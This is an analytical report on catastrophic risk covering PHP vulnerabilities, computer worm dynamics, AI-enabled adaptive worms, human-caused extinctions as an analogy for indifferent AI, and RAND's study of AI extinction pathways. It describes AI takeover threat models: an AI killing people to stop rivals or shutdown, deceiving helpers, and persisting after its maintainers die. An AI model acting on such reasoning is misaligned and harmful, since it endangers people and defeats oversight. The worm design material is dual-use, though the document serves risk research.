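Yet no mass exploitation had come to light by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The confirmed successes were on a decoy server that a researcher had set up to make the attack easy. The security company Trail of Bits had a much more reliable version of the attack but did not release it.

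Many organisations patched quickly, but they were also lucky. The security writer Adrian Sanabria noted in late October that the flaws were very hard to exploit and that the public attack programs did not seem to work. Attackers might have used an easier flaw to break into many sites before the fixes arrived, so the quiet outcome is weak evidence of how well defenders would cope with one. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted.

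Knowing about a flaw did not guarantee a fix either. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Defenders had blocked one version of the attack, but in November another flaw reopened the same route, as Arghire (2026) describes in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

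### Attackers who wait

One view is that defenders will keep up because growing danger gives them more reason to invest. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares fears that attackers will gain a huge advantage with past predictions that the world would run out of oil. Software companies also have an advantage over most attackers because they can use AI to search their own code before releasing it.

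Adaptation works best against attackers who reveal their methods gradually. An attacker who understands how defenders learn might skip the small attacks and save everything for one large one, giving defenders no chance to adapt to his methods beforehand.

An attacker who waits risks defenders discovering his method before he uses it. Suppose he knows ten flaws, and defenders have a 5% chance each month of independently finding and fixing any given one. After a year, each flaw has a 54% chance of still working. A plan that needs all ten then has a 0.2% chance of still working, while a plan that can use any one of them has a chance above 99.9%. Faster searching and repair by defenders would therefore do most to stop complicated plans.

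An attacker who waits also misses the practice that Aum Shinrikyo got from its failures and the insurgents in Afghanistan got from their attacks. AI could make up for some of this lost practice if it let the attacker rehearse in realistic simulations. A misaligned AI might also wait, but an indifferent optimizer with no reason to hide would be more likely to cause small harms first, which would give people a chance to respond before it could cause larger ones.

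## Self-spreading malware as a test case

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Most attackers need more people or more time to do more damage, but a worm's author can do all the work before releasing it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites an estimate that Sasser, a worm released in 2004, took about two months of one person's work. It infected between 500,000 and a million machines, which comes to one or two seconds of labour per machine. Past worms can therefore help test what happens to losses when the scale of an attack no longer depends on manpower.

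### How a worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe the growth of a worm with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of others that each infected machine reaches per unit of time at the start. The factor (1 − a) slows the growth later on, when more of the worm's attempts land on machines it already has. The solution is

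a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. The model assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that K is the same everywhere and that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, fitted this curve closely in its early stages. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached at least 75,000 in total. That doubling time gives K = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, so unchecked exponential growth would take about 138 seconds. The logistic curve is slower because vulnerable machines run out:

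| Time after release | Machines infected in the model |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 |
| 2 minutes | 14,000 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 37,500 (half) |
| 3 minutes | 73,000 |

The real worm spread even more slowly because its own traffic clogged the networks it was using, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

More attackers would have made almost no difference. If 1,000 people had each released a copy at the same moment, Slammer would have reached the halfway point 85 seconds sooner and infected the same 75,000 machines. In this model, K determines only how quickly the worm reaches its limit, which is the number of vulnerable machines.

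When defenders can respond, a worm's speed affects how much damage it does. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did not limit the spread because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. An earlier worm, Code Red, infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, but the number of infected machines doubled only about every 37 minutes. At that rate, a worm starting on one machine would infect about 850 in six hours, so a quick response could still prevent nearly all of the damage.

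### Four worms compared

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to disrupt much of the internet. He apparently meant it as an experiment, but it copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they slowed to a crawl. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* credits the episode with making clear the need for security norms and laws.

The two most costly worms probably came from states. North Korea apparently released WannaCry in May 2017 to collect ransoms, and Russia released NotPetya the following month to damage Ukraine. The table uses Halstead and Righetti's figures for both. The figures for the Morris worm are rough estimates made at the time.

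| Worm | Apparent aim | Machines infected | Loss | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Experiment | About 6,000 | $100,000 to $10 million | Programmers shared fixes within days |
| Slammer (2003) | Unknown | At least 75,000 | No reliable estimate | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
| WannaCry (2017) | Ransom | About 230,000 | About $1 billion | A researcher triggered an accidental kill switch |
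| NotPetya (2017) | Damage to Ukraine | About 670,000 | About $10 billion | Its design largely confined it to networks with links to Ukraine |

None of these attackers seems to have wanted to do as much damage as possible worldwide. Slammer carried no destructive code. It caused flight cancellations and cash machine outages only by overloading networks and database servers. SpaceDaily quotes computer scientist Nicholas Weaver as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

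The same is true of most other large worms. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 and found that only four damaged data. About a quarter may have been meant to cause widespread destruction, and another quarter were clearly meant to make money. The rest include attacks on particular targets, displays of skill and worms whose motive is unknown.

### The worst case and the tail of cyber losses

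In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Weaver and Paxson tried to estimate the damage from the worst plausible worm, one that attacked common Windows services and carried highly destructive code. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reports their $50 billion figure for the United States and describes the calculation as crude. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion, and that modest changes to the code would have been enough. By that estimate, NotPetya did about a tenth of its potential damage, and WannaCry about a hundredth.

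If these estimates are roughly right, the costliest worms on record are a poor guide to the losses from a worm designed to do the most damage. But both worst-case estimates are for attacks that never happened, and nobody has tested whether emergency repairs would have limited the losses.

The losses from past worms are too few and too uncertain for fitting a tail distribution. One dataset puts the damage from SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) at $65 billion and $67 billion, which would make each several times as costly as NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti consider both figures substantial overestimates because many of the dataset's sources had reasons to exaggerate and did not explain their methods.

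Data breaches provide better numbers. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records lost in a breach followed a power law with a survival exponent of about 0.7. A breach above a given size in the tail therefore had about a 20% chance of being at least ten times that size, compared with 4% for terrorist attacks and 23% for wars. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) preferred a log-normal distribution, which also has a heavy tail but falls off faster at the largest sizes.

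Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) found an even heavier tail in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, but with a cut-off. Their survival exponent had fallen to 0.37 by 2015, when the largest possible breach was about 200 million records. The study for insurers that extrapolated cyber losses to 1,000 times the largest in its data holds only if there is no such cut-off within that range. All these breach studies count stolen records, though, and losses from worms that destroy data could have a quite different tail.

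### Why worms fell short of the worst case

The number of vulnerable machines is the firmest limit on a worm's spread. Slammer exploited a single flaw in one family of database software, and Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. Repairs also slow a worm down, because more of its attempts to infect machines fail. When Code Red became active again in August 2001, it grew at less than 40% of its July rate. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between the two outbreaks.

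Mistakes by their creators also limited several worms. Every copy of Code Red's first version tried the same sequences of addresses, so it infected few machines until a corrected version appeared six days later. WannaCry's accidental kill switch stopped it after seven hours, and errors in its payment system helped keep the total ransom to about $250,000, a tiny fraction of the damage. But mistakes can also increase the harm. One mistake caused most of the Morris worm's damage, and much of NotPetya's cost may have come from spreading further than Russia intended.

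An attacker with a capable AI could probably find many such mistakes before release. Fixing them would remove some of the accidents that limited past worms, but it would also help an attacker who wanted to confine a worm to one country.

Better defences after 2003 made worms too difficult for most individuals to develop. Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP in 2004, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%, and email filters blocked the messages that had carried most early worms. According to a study that Halstead and Righetti cite, the average work needed to write malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten person-months in 2018. WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a person-year of state-level skill. Both relied on tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017.

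Automation had therefore moved the work earlier rather than eliminating it. Infecting another machine took almost no effort, but somebody first had to find a flaw that would let the worm spread widely without users doing anything, and write code to exploit it.

Criminals also had reasons to avoid a very large outbreak. Conficker infected about 10 million machines in 2008 and drew so much attention that the gang behind it considered the network too dangerous to use. A worm can also spread to the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies. North Korea has since made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry.

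### Attacks on software packages since 2025

Worms returned in September 2025 with Shai-Hulud, which spread through npm, a public library of software packages that programmers build into their own products. The worm took over developers' accounts and published infected versions of their packages, which then infected other developers. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the response included the removal of the infected packages, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency and stricter publishing rules at npm.

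These measures did not end the attacks. In November 2025 a new wave infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under 24 hours, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded two more campaigns in April 2026. Akamai, another security company, describes another wave on 11 May. The worm's source code appeared publicly the next day, so other attackers could reuse it.

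The most widely used packages hit so far were compromised by ChainDrop, a variant that appeared in August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counts over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher number. The two billion monthly installs measure how heavily programmers use those packages, and ChainDrop could have infected far fewer machines.

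Shai-Hulud and its variants came back at least five times in a year, so blocking one wave did not stop later ones from using the same method. But later waves were not always larger. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that a known version reappeared in September after 111 days, in only four package releases. A central library gives defenders an advantage they lacked against Slammer, because its operator can remove an infected package for everyone at once.

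The attackers' aims seem familiar too. ChainDrop stole information from the machines it infected, which is more useful to a thief than destroying them.

### How AI could change worms

AI could help more people write a worm. At present, mainly states can develop the kind of tool behind WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti asked small groups of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months. An estimated 10,000 to 100,000 people are individual professional hackers, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people.

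If that ability became widespread and attackers could download the AI model and run it without safeguards, the typical respondent thought a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 would be about three times as likely. Expected annual losses rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about how many attackers would be willing to release such a worm. The median expert did not expect AI to provide this much help until 2031. Halstead and Righetti now think that forecast looks conservative, and AI models' later success against AISI's hardest test network supports this view.

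AI could also become part of the worm itself. Conventional worms follow fixed instructions and can't infect a machine that lacks the flaw they were written to exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a freely available language model to choose a different approach for each machine. The worm runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so according to the paper, each further infection costs the attacker nothing. The safeguards of commercial AI services can't stop such a worm because it doesn't use those services.

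The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. Over 15 runs, it infected an average of nearly three-quarters of them within a week, according to 张 (2026), in *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战*. If it started from one machine and followed the logistic curve, the number of infections doubled about once a day at first. Slammer's infections doubled about ten thousand times as fast. At one doubling a day, a worm would need more than two weeks to reach 75,000 machines, which would give defenders time to notice.

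An adaptive worm's main advantage is a higher limit on how many machines it can infect. Suppose each flaw exists on 2% of machines. A worm that exploits one flaw can infect at most 2% of machines, but a worm that can exploit 50 unrelated flaws can infect about 64%. Repairing one flaw would stop the first worm but barely affect the second.

Having to run an AI model on stolen machines still seriously limits self-spreading malware. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study in which 15 cheap television boxes together ran a medium-sized model. Zhang reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. In a simulation, a more capable model spread to all eight devices in four of five attempts. Anthropic found no complete malicious program of this kind in use, but it projected that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the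 end of 2026.

The size of the models also helps defenders. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while an AI worm may have to move several gigabytes to each new group of machines. Anthropic suggests that internet providers could look for these transfers and isolate the infected devices. Smaller models, or worms that infect only machines with a suitable model already installed, would weaken this defence.

### From infected machines to deaths

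Nobody has firmly attributed a death to any of the four worms in the table, although some disrupted emergency and medical services. Slammer disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% at infected hospitals but that mortality did not change. The study covered one week and a limited number of hospitals, so it could easily have missed a few extra deaths.

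Automated spreading removed the labour of reaching each new computer, but attackers still had to turn control of a computer into physical harm. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, shows how much work that can take. Halstead and Righetti cite a former head of the CIA who put the cost of the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spying and tests on replica centrifuges. Most of that work was specific to one type of target, so it would not have helped much against another. An AI that could work out how unfamiliar industrial equipment operates might make such preparation much cheaper, but an attacker would still need targets whose failure would kill people.

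Like a computer worm, a pathogen spreads without further effort from whoever released it, but the infection can kill people directly. The low death toll from computer worms is therefore weak evidence that an engineered epidemic would kill few people.

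## Harm without hostility: how humans drove other species extinct

Humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, though hardly anyone wanted to. Hunters wanted meat, farmers wanted fields, and sailors gave little thought to the species that rats from their ships would eat ashore. These people were optimizers indifferent to the survival of whole species, which makes human-caused extinction the closest historical parallel to a misaligned AI that is not hostile to people.

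### Hunting, habitat loss and introduced animals

The passenger pigeon of North America was possibly the most abundant bird on Earth two centuries ago. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the bird to illustrate how small populations collapse, puts its numbers in the 19th century at about 4 billion. The last one died in 1914. People killed the birds in huge numbers and cleared the hardwood forests they lived in, but this only partly explains the extinction. The pigeons relied on large flocks to escape predators and to find food and breeding sites, so once people had broken the population into small groups, those groups kept shrinking. An agent can therefore wipe out a population without hunting down its last members.

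Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, disappeared faster. A shipwrecked Russian expedition came across the last population in 1741, on the Commander Islands in the Bering Sea, and by about 1768 it had been wiped out by hunters, sailors and fur traders who ate the animals' meat and fat. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* argues that the species had started to decline before Palaeolithic humans reached the region. However, *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* points out that deep channels had always isolated the Commander Islands population, so its genes may be a poor guide to the species as a whole.

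On islands, the animals that people brought often did more damage than the people. Many island birds had evolved without ground predators, and some could not fly. When settlers reached Mauritius in the 17th century, their pigs and rats ate the eggs of the dodo, which nested on the ground. Something similar may have happened on the Australian mainland, where the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil disappeared at about the time people introduced the dingo. Both species survived on Tasmania, which the dingo never reached.

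Islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. The Mascarenes (which include Mauritius), Hawaii and New Zealand account for 26 of the 32 island bird genera counted as lost in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*.

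Today, most of the danger to other species comes from people who have no interest in the animals they harm. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt sorted about 780 endangered species by their main threat. Habitat destruction threatened about 46% of them, and invasive species, including diseases, about 32%. Hunting and fishing threatened only 17%. The remaining 5% faced climate change, pollution or natural disasters.

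### Why the usual feedback failed

Most predators never exterminate their prey. Steinhardt gives two reasons. Prey species evolve better defences as their predators improve, and a predator that makes its prey too rare goes hungry. The standard textbook model of predators and prey captures the second reason:

dN/dt = (r − aP) × N

dP/dt = (baN − m) × P

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Without predators, the prey would grow at rate r. Each predator kills a share a of the prey per year, each kill supports b new predators, and predators die at rate m. If the predators eat nothing else, their numbers fall whenever N is below m/(ba). Once there are fewer than r/a predators, the prey recover.

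Humans had other food, so their numbers did not fall when one prey species became scarce. A band that hunted mammoths could also live on deer, fish and plants. In the model, P then stays constant and the second equation is no longer needed. If aP is greater than r, the prey decline until none are left.

Suppose a herd of a million animals would grow by 5% a year, and people kill 7% a year. The herd shrinks by about 2% a year and is down to its last animal after roughly 690 years. Hunting at the same rate would not endanger a species that could grow by 50% a year. This helps explain why so many of the victims were large animals, which breed slowly.

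The fur traders who ate sea cows had come mainly for sea otters, so they still had a reason to sail when sea cows were scarce. They also competed with each other. A crew that spared an animal left it for the next ship and gained little by holding back, even if the crews as a group would have been better off with a lasting supply of meat.

Having other food can also save a species, if hunters stop looking for it once it becomes hard to find. That did not help animals that hunters kept meeting while looking for something else. Rarity can also raise an animal's value. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, may once have numbered in the millions. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* concludes that it vanished quickly. Hunters killed the last known pair in Iceland in 1844 because collectors wanted specimens.

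Steinhardt concludes that a predator usually causes extinctions only if it eats several species and enters an environment where the prey are not adapted to it. Similar conditions apply to diseases. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of animals to infect, unless it can survive long outside them or live in another species that it doesn't kill. Humans met both conditions for predators. They also hunted in coordinated groups, used tools, and reshaped the land with fire.

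### How many species humans have destroyed

Steinhardt starts from a background rate of about one extinction per million years for each species. At that rate, about 4% of species would die out over 40,000 years. He reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly ten times the expected share.

The 34% figure cannot be right for all mammals. About 5,500 mammal species exist today, so a 34% loss would mean that about 2,800 others had disappeared. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) draws on the same 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky that Steinhardt follows, and reports almost 180 extinct species of land vertebrates weighing at least 45 kg. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports very few losses on the continents among mammals weighing less than 10 kg. The true share for all mammals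 was probably closer to 3%, so Steinhardt's figure presumably refers only to large mammals.

For the largest animals, the losses were even worse than he suggests. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed at least a tonne, only 11 survived. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, by Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, puts the average rate in the fossil record at 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. At that rate, about 5 of the 57 would have died out in 50,000 years.

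| Group | Period | Species lost | Expected at the fossil rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating land mammals of at least 1,000 kg | About 50,000 years | 46 of 57 (81%) | 5 |
| All mammals | Past 500 years | 80 of 5,570 (1.4%) | 5 |

Steinhardt also writes that a few per cent of all species have died out in the past 500 years, but Barnosky and colleagues wrote "a few per cent of assessed species". Specialists had assessed fewer than 3% of named species, and they often start with species that seem to be in trouble, which inflates the share. In the groups where they had assessed every species, such as birds and amphibians, the loss was between zero and about 1%.

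More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether such counts are too high or too low. The study of lost genera describes recent extinctions as rare, concentrated in a few places and slowing. But Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, argue that many birds vanished without leaving a known trace.

Counting extinct species also leaves out most of the deaths. The fur trade cut the number of sea otters from between 150,000 and 300,000 to about 2,000, according to *Species recovery and recolonization of past habitats*. The species lost about 99% of its population but survived, so it does not appear in any table of extinctions. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000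 years. A forecast of human deaths would have to treat a loss on that scale as a catastrophe even if humanity recovered.

### The dispute over climate

Nobody doubts that people exterminated the passenger pigeon, but the cause of the older extinctions is still disputed. They happened as the last ice age peaked and ended, so climate change could have killed many of the animals.

Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate change as the explanation. Large mammals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many ate a wide range of foods. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places. Where no earlier human species had lived, they happened around or after the arrival of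 modern humans. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moas, survived until about 600 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable.

Others give climate a larger role. Koch and Barnosky concluded that humans caused most of the extinctions but that climate change affected their timing and perhaps their extent. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) found that human arrival and climate together best explained the pattern. Cardini notes that one very recent modelling study attributed the extinctions to humans and another to climate. Lemoine, who led the first, is also one of Svenning's co-authors, so that study is not independent of Svenning's work. Archaeologists have also found little direct evidence of hunting, with few kill sites overall and none in Australia, which lost every land animal over 50 kg.

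Genetic evidence favours the human explanation. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines* reconstructed the population histories of 139 living species of large mammals and found that 91% had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits changes in climate.

### Why large mammals survived in Africa

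Africa kept far more of its large mammals than other continents, though it still lost several, including a species of elephant and a giant buffalo. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and adapted as their hunting gradually improved. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such chance to adapt before skilled hunters arrived. Svenning and colleagues admit that it is unclear how the African animals adapted.

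Another possibility is that early humans had long since wiped out Africa's most vulnerable species, leaving only the tougher ones. The largest tortoises, for example, disappeared from Africa first. Diseases that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept the number of hunters down.

If gradual exposure protected African animals, how quickly a new agent becomes capable may matter as much as how capable it becomes. People who lived for generations with slowly improving AI might develop habits and institutions that kept them safe. If AI gained those capabilities within a few years, people would be more like the moas, which had little time to adapt to humans.

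### Whether an AI would bother to spare people

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a very powerful AI with no concern for people would destroy them. The AI could use the energy in living things for almost any goal. It might also build structures around the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth. There is far more energy elsewhere, but that would not protect people, because the AI could take both. Killing people would also stop them from building a second powerful AI that might compete with the first.

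Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there because some people like them. He thinks making an AI care about humans in this way, even slightly, would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the argument leaves out how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that this would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by about a month. The AI would spare people if it were willing to give up a larger share of its resources than keeping them alive takes, and that share is so small that almost any concern for them would be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more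 than that on protecting nature, or even on respecting gods they don't believe in. By the same arithmetic, a billionth is about $100,000 a year.

Soares answered that his argument concerned only a completely indifferent AI. He accepted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace humans with a version it preferred. Farming provides a precedent, since people valued cattle enough to raise them in enormous numbers while the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out.

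Christiano considered billions of deaths about as likely as not if AI took over, mainly for reasons other than indifference. AIs fighting one another might be unable to risk even a short delay, because the faster side could take everything. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no other way to control them. An AI might also have a particular use for the Earth, or dislike humans.

The size of c depends on how much the AI already controls. Christiano's figures assume that it can reach resources far beyond the Earth. If it is instead confined to this planet, and people need 5% of the land and energy it could otherwise use, sparing them would take 5% of its resources. That is at least 50 million times the share in Christiano's estimate, and slight concern would no longer be enough. If so, people would be in the most danger from an AI that was strong enough to defeat them but had not yet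 expanded into space.

The history of extinctions partly supports Christiano. A hungry crew in the Bering Sea would have had to give up a large share of its food to spare the sea cows, whereas a rich country can protect a species for a tiny share of its income. *Genomic signatures of near-extinction and rebirth of the crested ibis* describes a species that has been recovering since 1981, when only seven birds remained in the wild. Since the early 1960s, Europe's bison population has grown more than 160-fold and its wolf population about 19-fold, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater public tolerance. Wolves kill livestock, so tolerating them means accepting some losses.

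But people helped these animals only after almost all of them had died. Wealth has not ended the losses either, since about 47% of mammal species weighing at least 10 kg are still at risk of extinction. Humans evolved to care for their young and for one another, so they may sympathise with animals more easily than an AI would with humans.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from the pigeons' case is that people design the AI that might harm them. Developers choose how to train an AI, can test it before release and can refuse to build the next one. Unlike any other species, people can also recognise a threat, warn one another, and offer an AI something in return for leaving them alone.

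People's ability to switch an AI off or create a rival to it could also make them a target. Mammoths could do neither to humans, so humans had no need to kill them as a precaution. An AI might have that reason to act against people, and the reason would be strongest while people could still stop it.

Most of the extinctions also took much longer than a human life. In South America, people killed now-extinct animals over about 10,000 years. If an AI pushed people aside that slowly, they would have many chances to respond. The sea cow's small, confined population disappeared within about 27 years of its discovery, but humans live on every continent and number more than 8 billion. Large numbers alone offer limited protection, since passenger pigeons were also numerous and still died out, though they could not change their behaviour when their flocks began to fail.

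In other respects, people may be worse placed than most animals. Many species survived human expansion because they were small, bred quickly and lived on things people did not want. Humans are large and breed slowly, and they occupy much of the land and use much of the energy that an AI might need. Humans also breathe the same air as other animals and depend on many of the same plants, so they can change the planet only so far before they harm themselves. Machines don't need oxygen, fresh water or a mild climate. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate and kill many people, and finds this more plausible than an AI blocking out the Sun.

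Because of these differences, no single extinction rate can serve as a forecast. *Homo sapiens* was present while 81% of the largest plant-eaters disappeared and while 1.4% of all mammals did. The first figure seems more relevant if people facing a powerful AI would be like mammoths, and the second if they would be like average mammals, but we can't tell from the figures which comparison is better. Steinhardt uses past human disasters to estimate a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within 25 years, then adds 10 percentage points for AI as a personal judgement, without directly applying either extinction rate.

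### Why records of war contain no such case

All the attackers in the data on war and terrorism were human. They needed food, breathable air and a tolerable climate, and usually other people to work, fight or trade with. They could not gain from making the planet uninhabitable, however little they cared about their victims.

People have caused enormous numbers of deaths as a by-product of other aims, but battle statistics leave most of them out. Steinhardt's list of 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity includes 28 famines, many of them partly caused by bad government policies, and 6 cases of forced labour. He also notes that disease killed more people than war did during the European colonisation of the Americas. These cases come closer to the harm an indifferent AI might do, but the governments, slave owners and colonists responsible depended on human labour and on land where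 people could live.

The historical death tolls therefore come from agents that depended on people or from forces, such as earthquakes, that could not plan. A longer record of the same kind would make the fitted slope more precise, but it would still include no capable agent that could do without humans.

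## What limits would remain for a highly capable attacker

An attacker with the will and skill to kill on a huge scale may still lack materials, be unable to reach most people, or attract attention too early. If each of these limits allows some number of deaths, the smallest number sets the death toll:

D = min(intent, skill, materials, reach, defences, physics)

Suppose an attacker's skill limits him to killing 1,000 people, his materials to 100,000 and his reach to 100 million, and that the other limits are higher still.

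| Limits that AI removes | Most deaths he can cause |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Materials only | 1,000 |
| Skill only | 100,000 |
| Skill and materials | 100 million |

With perfect skill, the attacker could make his attack at most a hundred times as large, because he would then run out of materials. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much AI improves skill and where the next limit lies. In the earlier example, AI made every attacker ten times as capable, and attacks above a given size became up to 25 times as frequent. If another limit held each attack to three times its old size, attacks above that size would become only about 4.7 times as frequent.

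In practice, lifting one limit can also raise the next, as with the linked barriers to a biological weapon.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, studied the highest of these limits with an engineer and a mathematician, as he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They set aside whether an AI would try, and counted only the death of every human as success.

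The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the conclusions of the full report:

| Method | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves | Possible, but likelihood unknown |
| Heating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases | Making huge quantities without anyone stopping it | "A true extinction threat", though AI's role is unclear |

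The report calls the last result a potential falsification of the hypothesis. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of such gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. This is physically possible, so the obstacles are industrial and political.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

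The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. The criticism is fair, because an optimizer that compared thousands of plans might find one that three researchers missed. RAND accepts that a capable adversary might combine methods. But the Observatory did not describe a better plan, and a reader of its post complained that it gave no concrete example.

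### The last survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill all but about one in every two million people to leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion.

Making a disease more lethal does not help an attacker kill people it never reaches. Suppose that 1% of the population lives in remote places or isolates itself in time. If the disease kills 99% of everyone else, about 163 million people survive. If it kills everyone it infects, 82 million still survive. The attacker would then have to find them, and RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

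In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews research on many possible causes and calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. One estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, puts the risk of extinction from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes below 1 in 870,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Even the epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, left survivors.

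Survivors would also need to feed themselves. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, wrecks infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. The post concludes that this would be fairly unlikely to cause extinction directly, partly because survivors could return to traditional farming. RAND is more cautious because a small population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

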